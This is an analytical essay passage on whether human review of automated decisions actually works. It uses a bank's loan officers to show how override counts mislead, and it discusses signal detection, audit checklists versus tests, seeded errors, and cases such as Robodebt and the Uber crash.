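Suppose the bank's model makes 10,000 decisions a month and 3 per cent of them, or 300, are wrong. The officers review every file. They catch 40 per cent of the wrong decisions, which corrects 120 and leaves 180. They also override 1 per cent of the 9,700 correct decisions, which adds 97 errors. The bank ends up with 277 errors instead of 300.

The override log contains 120 + 97 = 217 entries. To an auditor, this looks like active review, with officers disagreeing with the model about ten times every working day. But the number of overrides depends on three things at once:

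overrides = N × [p × d + (1 − p) × w]

Here N is the number of decisions, p is the model's error rate, d is the share of wrong outputs that officers catch, and w is the share of correct outputs that they wrongly override. The log records N and the number of overrides. Even if the bank also knows p, it has one equation with two unknowns, d and w, so officers with very different values of d and w can produce the same number of overrides.

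| Reviewers | Overrides | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's officers | 217 | 120 | 97 | 277 |
| Highly skilled officers | 217 | 210 | 7 | 97 |
| Officers who pick files at random | 217 | 7 | 210 | 503 |

When the only possible decisions are approve and refuse, review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. The bank could check this with little work by re-examining the 217 overridden files, and would find that 120 of the overrides, or 55 per cent, were right. It still would not know how many errors the officers missed. An officer who overrides only the ten most obvious mistakes is right every time she overrides, but she misses the other 290 errors.

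Of the 9,783 outputs that nobody changed, 180 (1.8 per cent) are errors that the reviewers missed. If an auditor draws 30 of the unchanged files and works through each herself, she has a 57 per cent chance of finding no errors. An auditor who only checks that each file has an approval would find nothing wrong however many she draws.

With a sample of 1,000, the bank would expect to find about 18 errors. Allowing for chance, the total number of missed errors could then plausibly be between about 105 and 280, which would mean that officers catch roughly 30 to 53 per cent of errors. This range is wide, but it rules out a claim that they catch well over half.

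In this example, review would add more errors than it removes if the model improved enough. If the model's error rate fell to 2 per cent and the officers worked exactly as before, they would correct 80 of 200 errors but introduce 98 new ones. The bank would then make 218 errors with review, compared with 200 without it. Review by these officers increases total errors whenever the model's error rate is below about 2.4 per cent, and a bank that never measures d and w would not notice this.

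These totals count all mistakes equally, though they often aren't equally bad. A hospital might accept 97 unnecessary follow-up scans to find 120 tumours it would otherwise have missed, but it would need to know both numbers to decide.

### Oversight as an excuse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He argues that weak oversight does harm by legitimising flawed systems. An agency that would otherwise have to fix or abandon an unreliable algorithm can keep using it because a person is supposed to catch its mistakes.

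The EDPS gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. Its providers relied on oncologists to notice, but many of them lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it with confidence. The EDPS also warns that an organisation may put less effort into testing a system if it assumes that people will catch its errors.

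Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review. His argument is strongest against policies that require a reviewer but never test whether the review works, and weaker against human review in general, because some arrangements work, as the Swedish mammography trial showed. His proposal would still allow arrangements backed by good evidence.

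The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a related problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites Elish's warning that overseers can become scapegoats for failures that began with designers or organisations.

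The loan officer fits this description well. Her name is on the 180 errors she let through. If a newspaper investigates the refusals, the bank can truthfully say that a trained employee with full authority approved each refusal, and not mention that it gave her only seconds to review each one.

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the EDPS, investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone and that Uber's design did too little to make sure she was paying attention. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. She was at fault, but Uber had given her the kind of monitoring job that people are known to do badly.

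### What accuracy leaves out

A defender of human review can reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. When the bank refuses the boat repairer, she may want to appeal to somebody who can change the decision and to know who is responsible for it. A model that makes fewer mistakes than a loan officer gives her neither. On this view, a reviewer could be worth having even if there were 300 errors instead of 277.

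Letting applicants contest decisions is a good reason to have people who can reconsider them, but it does little to justify the bank's current arrangement. An officer who quickly approves refusals before they go out never hears from the applicant, so she doesn't help the applicant contest the decision. An officer who handles appeals would hear that the applicant's income is seasonal, which the model might have missed. She can do that even if nobody has reviewed the other 9,999 files.

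Appeals can also fail because people don't know about them. One of the patients suing Cigna says he did not know he could appeal. The EDPS says organisations should explain a decision well enough for the person affected to understand, review and challenge it.

Naming the officer who reviewed a decision makes someone accountable, but the bank has named the wrong person if she had neither the time nor the authority to decide otherwise. A bank that justifies human review by saying it lets applicants contest decisions should measure whether it does, for example by recording how many applicants appeal, how long they wait and how often an appeal changes the result. It should not then tell its auditor that the same review protects against wrong outputs.

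### Checklists and tests

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe a range of ways to check whether oversight works, from simple checklists to experiments. This is a position paper about the EU AI Act and has no new data, but an auditor of a management system faces the same choice of methods.

A checklist turns the law's wording into items an auditor can tick, such as whether overseers have learned about their tendency to trust the system too much and whether there is a stop button. Checklists are quick and cheap to use, and every organisation gets the same questions. But the bank in the example could meet every item and still catch only 40 per cent of the errors.

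In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set period while somebody records whether they notice wrong outputs, step in when they should, and override correctly. An organisation could also compare two designs, such as different kinds of explanation, to see which helps its staff more. Langer and colleagues point out that these studies require people who know how to run and interpret them. The results may not carry over from one setting to another, and it is unclear how often to repeat the test after the AI system or the staff change.

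One proposal is to use a checklist and add a test where the checklist leaves the answer unclear. But checklist results rarely look unclear. The bank's role descriptions, training records and logs would all seem fine, so nothing would trigger the test. It would be safer to require a test wherever an organisation relies on people to catch errors that could seriously harm someone, and to accept a checklist alone elsewhere.

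Langer and colleagues also warn about audits that rely on justifications written afterwards, because in hindsight an organisation can defend almost any arrangement as the best possible one. The obvious remedy is to set the pass mark before the test. If the bank writes down in January that officers should catch at least 70 per cent of errors, it can't easily claim in June that 40 per cent was good enough. The bank has to set the mark itself because the public headings of the draft European standard don't include one.

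Some questions, such as whether a set of loan decisions is fair, have no answer key. A test can still cover clear-cut errors, such as an income total the model got wrong.

### Working out why reviewers missed something

A detection rate of 40 per cent tells the bank that it has a problem, but not what to fix. The framework by Gaube and colleagues, 20 researchers from several disciplines, is useful here. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they break it down into conditions that can fail separately. Applied to the boat repairer's file, the questions would be:

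- Was the information available? The statements from April to September may have been missing.
- Did the officer notice it? They may have been in an attachment she never opened.
- Did she interpret it correctly? She may have read a quiet winter as a failing business.
- Was she able to act? She may have needed a manager's signature.
- Was there a workable way to intervene? The refusal may already have gone out.

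Another idea they use is signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones from how readily she overrides. The usual measure of the first is:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(wrongful override rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. For officers who catch 40 per cent of errors and wrongly override 1 per cent of correct outputs, d′ is −0.25 − (−2.33), or about 2.1. A manager worried by the missed errors might tell them to override more often. If they then catch 60 per cent of errors but are no better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, the standard form of the theory predicts that they will wrongly override about 3.4 per cent of correct outputs. They would correct 180 errors and add about 334, leaving the bank with about 454. To do better, they need more time, better information or practice,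 which would raise d′.

Gaube and colleagues provide a template for documenting who oversees what, which they tried out on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, it revealed that two overseers shared a duty and could each end up relying on the other to do it. An auditor can find this kind of flaw on paper. But they leave open how to measure whether oversight works, and an organisation could fill in their template as mechanically as any checklist.

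### What a management system could record

ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set stricter requirements for itself, and the internal audits it mandates must cover those as well as ISO's own. If the bank adopts the measures below, its auditors will have better evidence to examine than an approval log.

| Measure | How the bank could record it | How the figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of seeded errors | The share of planted mistakes that officers correct | Planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones |
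| Wrongful overrides | A second officer re-decides a sample without seeing the first decision or the model's | Both officers may misread the same file |
| Time per case | The median, and the share of files closed too fast for anyone to have read them | An officer can leave a file open while she does something else |
| Workload | Files per officer per hour, after subtracting time for other duties | A monthly average hides the busiest days |
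| Authority used without penalty | What happened after each override: reversals by managers, effects on targets and appraisals | Officers who expect trouble may never override at all |

The bank already has the figures for workload. If three officers each have 130 working hours a month and share 10,000 files, they have 2 minutes and 20 seconds per file. A single officer would have 47 seconds. An auditor can calculate the time per file during the opening meeting, and if it is less than the time needed to read a bank statement, she has little need for the other measures.

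Reviewers' authority is harder to record, but experience suggests that it matters a great deal. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could formally change a category, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, some local managers discouraged or even prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated debt notices from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but their targets rewarded them for issuing more. In both cases, an auditor reading the role descriptions would have concluded that people were in charge.

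Pressure on reviewers can be implicit. The EDPS also describes a European Commission study of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness whether or not anyone had spelled those interests out. An auditor should therefore interview officers without their managers present and ask about the last time one of them overruled the model. ISO/IEC 42001's guidance recommends protecting staff who report concerns from reprisals. The bank could extend the same protection to staff who override the model in good faith.

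### Cost and gaming

Testing takes little extra time, at least for work like the bank's. If a proper review takes five minutes, reviewing 10,000 files a month takes 833 hours. Re-deciding 1,000 of them once a year would take another 83 hours, adding less than 1 per cent to the year's review time. Seeded errors are an even more efficient way to measure detection, because every planted file is informative, whereas most re-decided files turn out to have been right. With 100 planted errors, the bank would know its detection rate to within about ten percentage points. Testing is harder where only scarce specialists can establish the right answer, as in radiology, and where a small firm handles too few cases to learn much from a sample.

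The results would be reliable for the bank as a whole but not for each officer. If 20 officers see five planted errors each, an officer who normally catches 40 per cent of errors has an 8 per cent chance of missing all five and about a 9 per cent chance of catching at least four. Ranking officers on these results would mostly reward luck. It would also give them a reason to warn each other about planted files.

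Once a measure affects pay or a certificate, people will find ways to improve the number without improving the review. An officer can catch every planted error by overriding anything that looks slightly odd, so the bank has to report wrongful overrides alongside the detection rate. Managers have more ways to cheat than officers do. They could plant only obvious errors, run the test in a quiet week, or give the test files to their best officers. Someone outside the department should choose the errors, preferably by copying real ones from past complaints, and spread them over ordinary working days.

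The bank should also compare the two ways of measuring detection. If officers catch 80 per cent of the planted errors but the re-decided sample implies they catch only 40 per cent of the real ones, the planted errors are too easy to spot or the officers have learned to recognise them. An auditor can ask for both figures and, if they differ widely, for an explanation.
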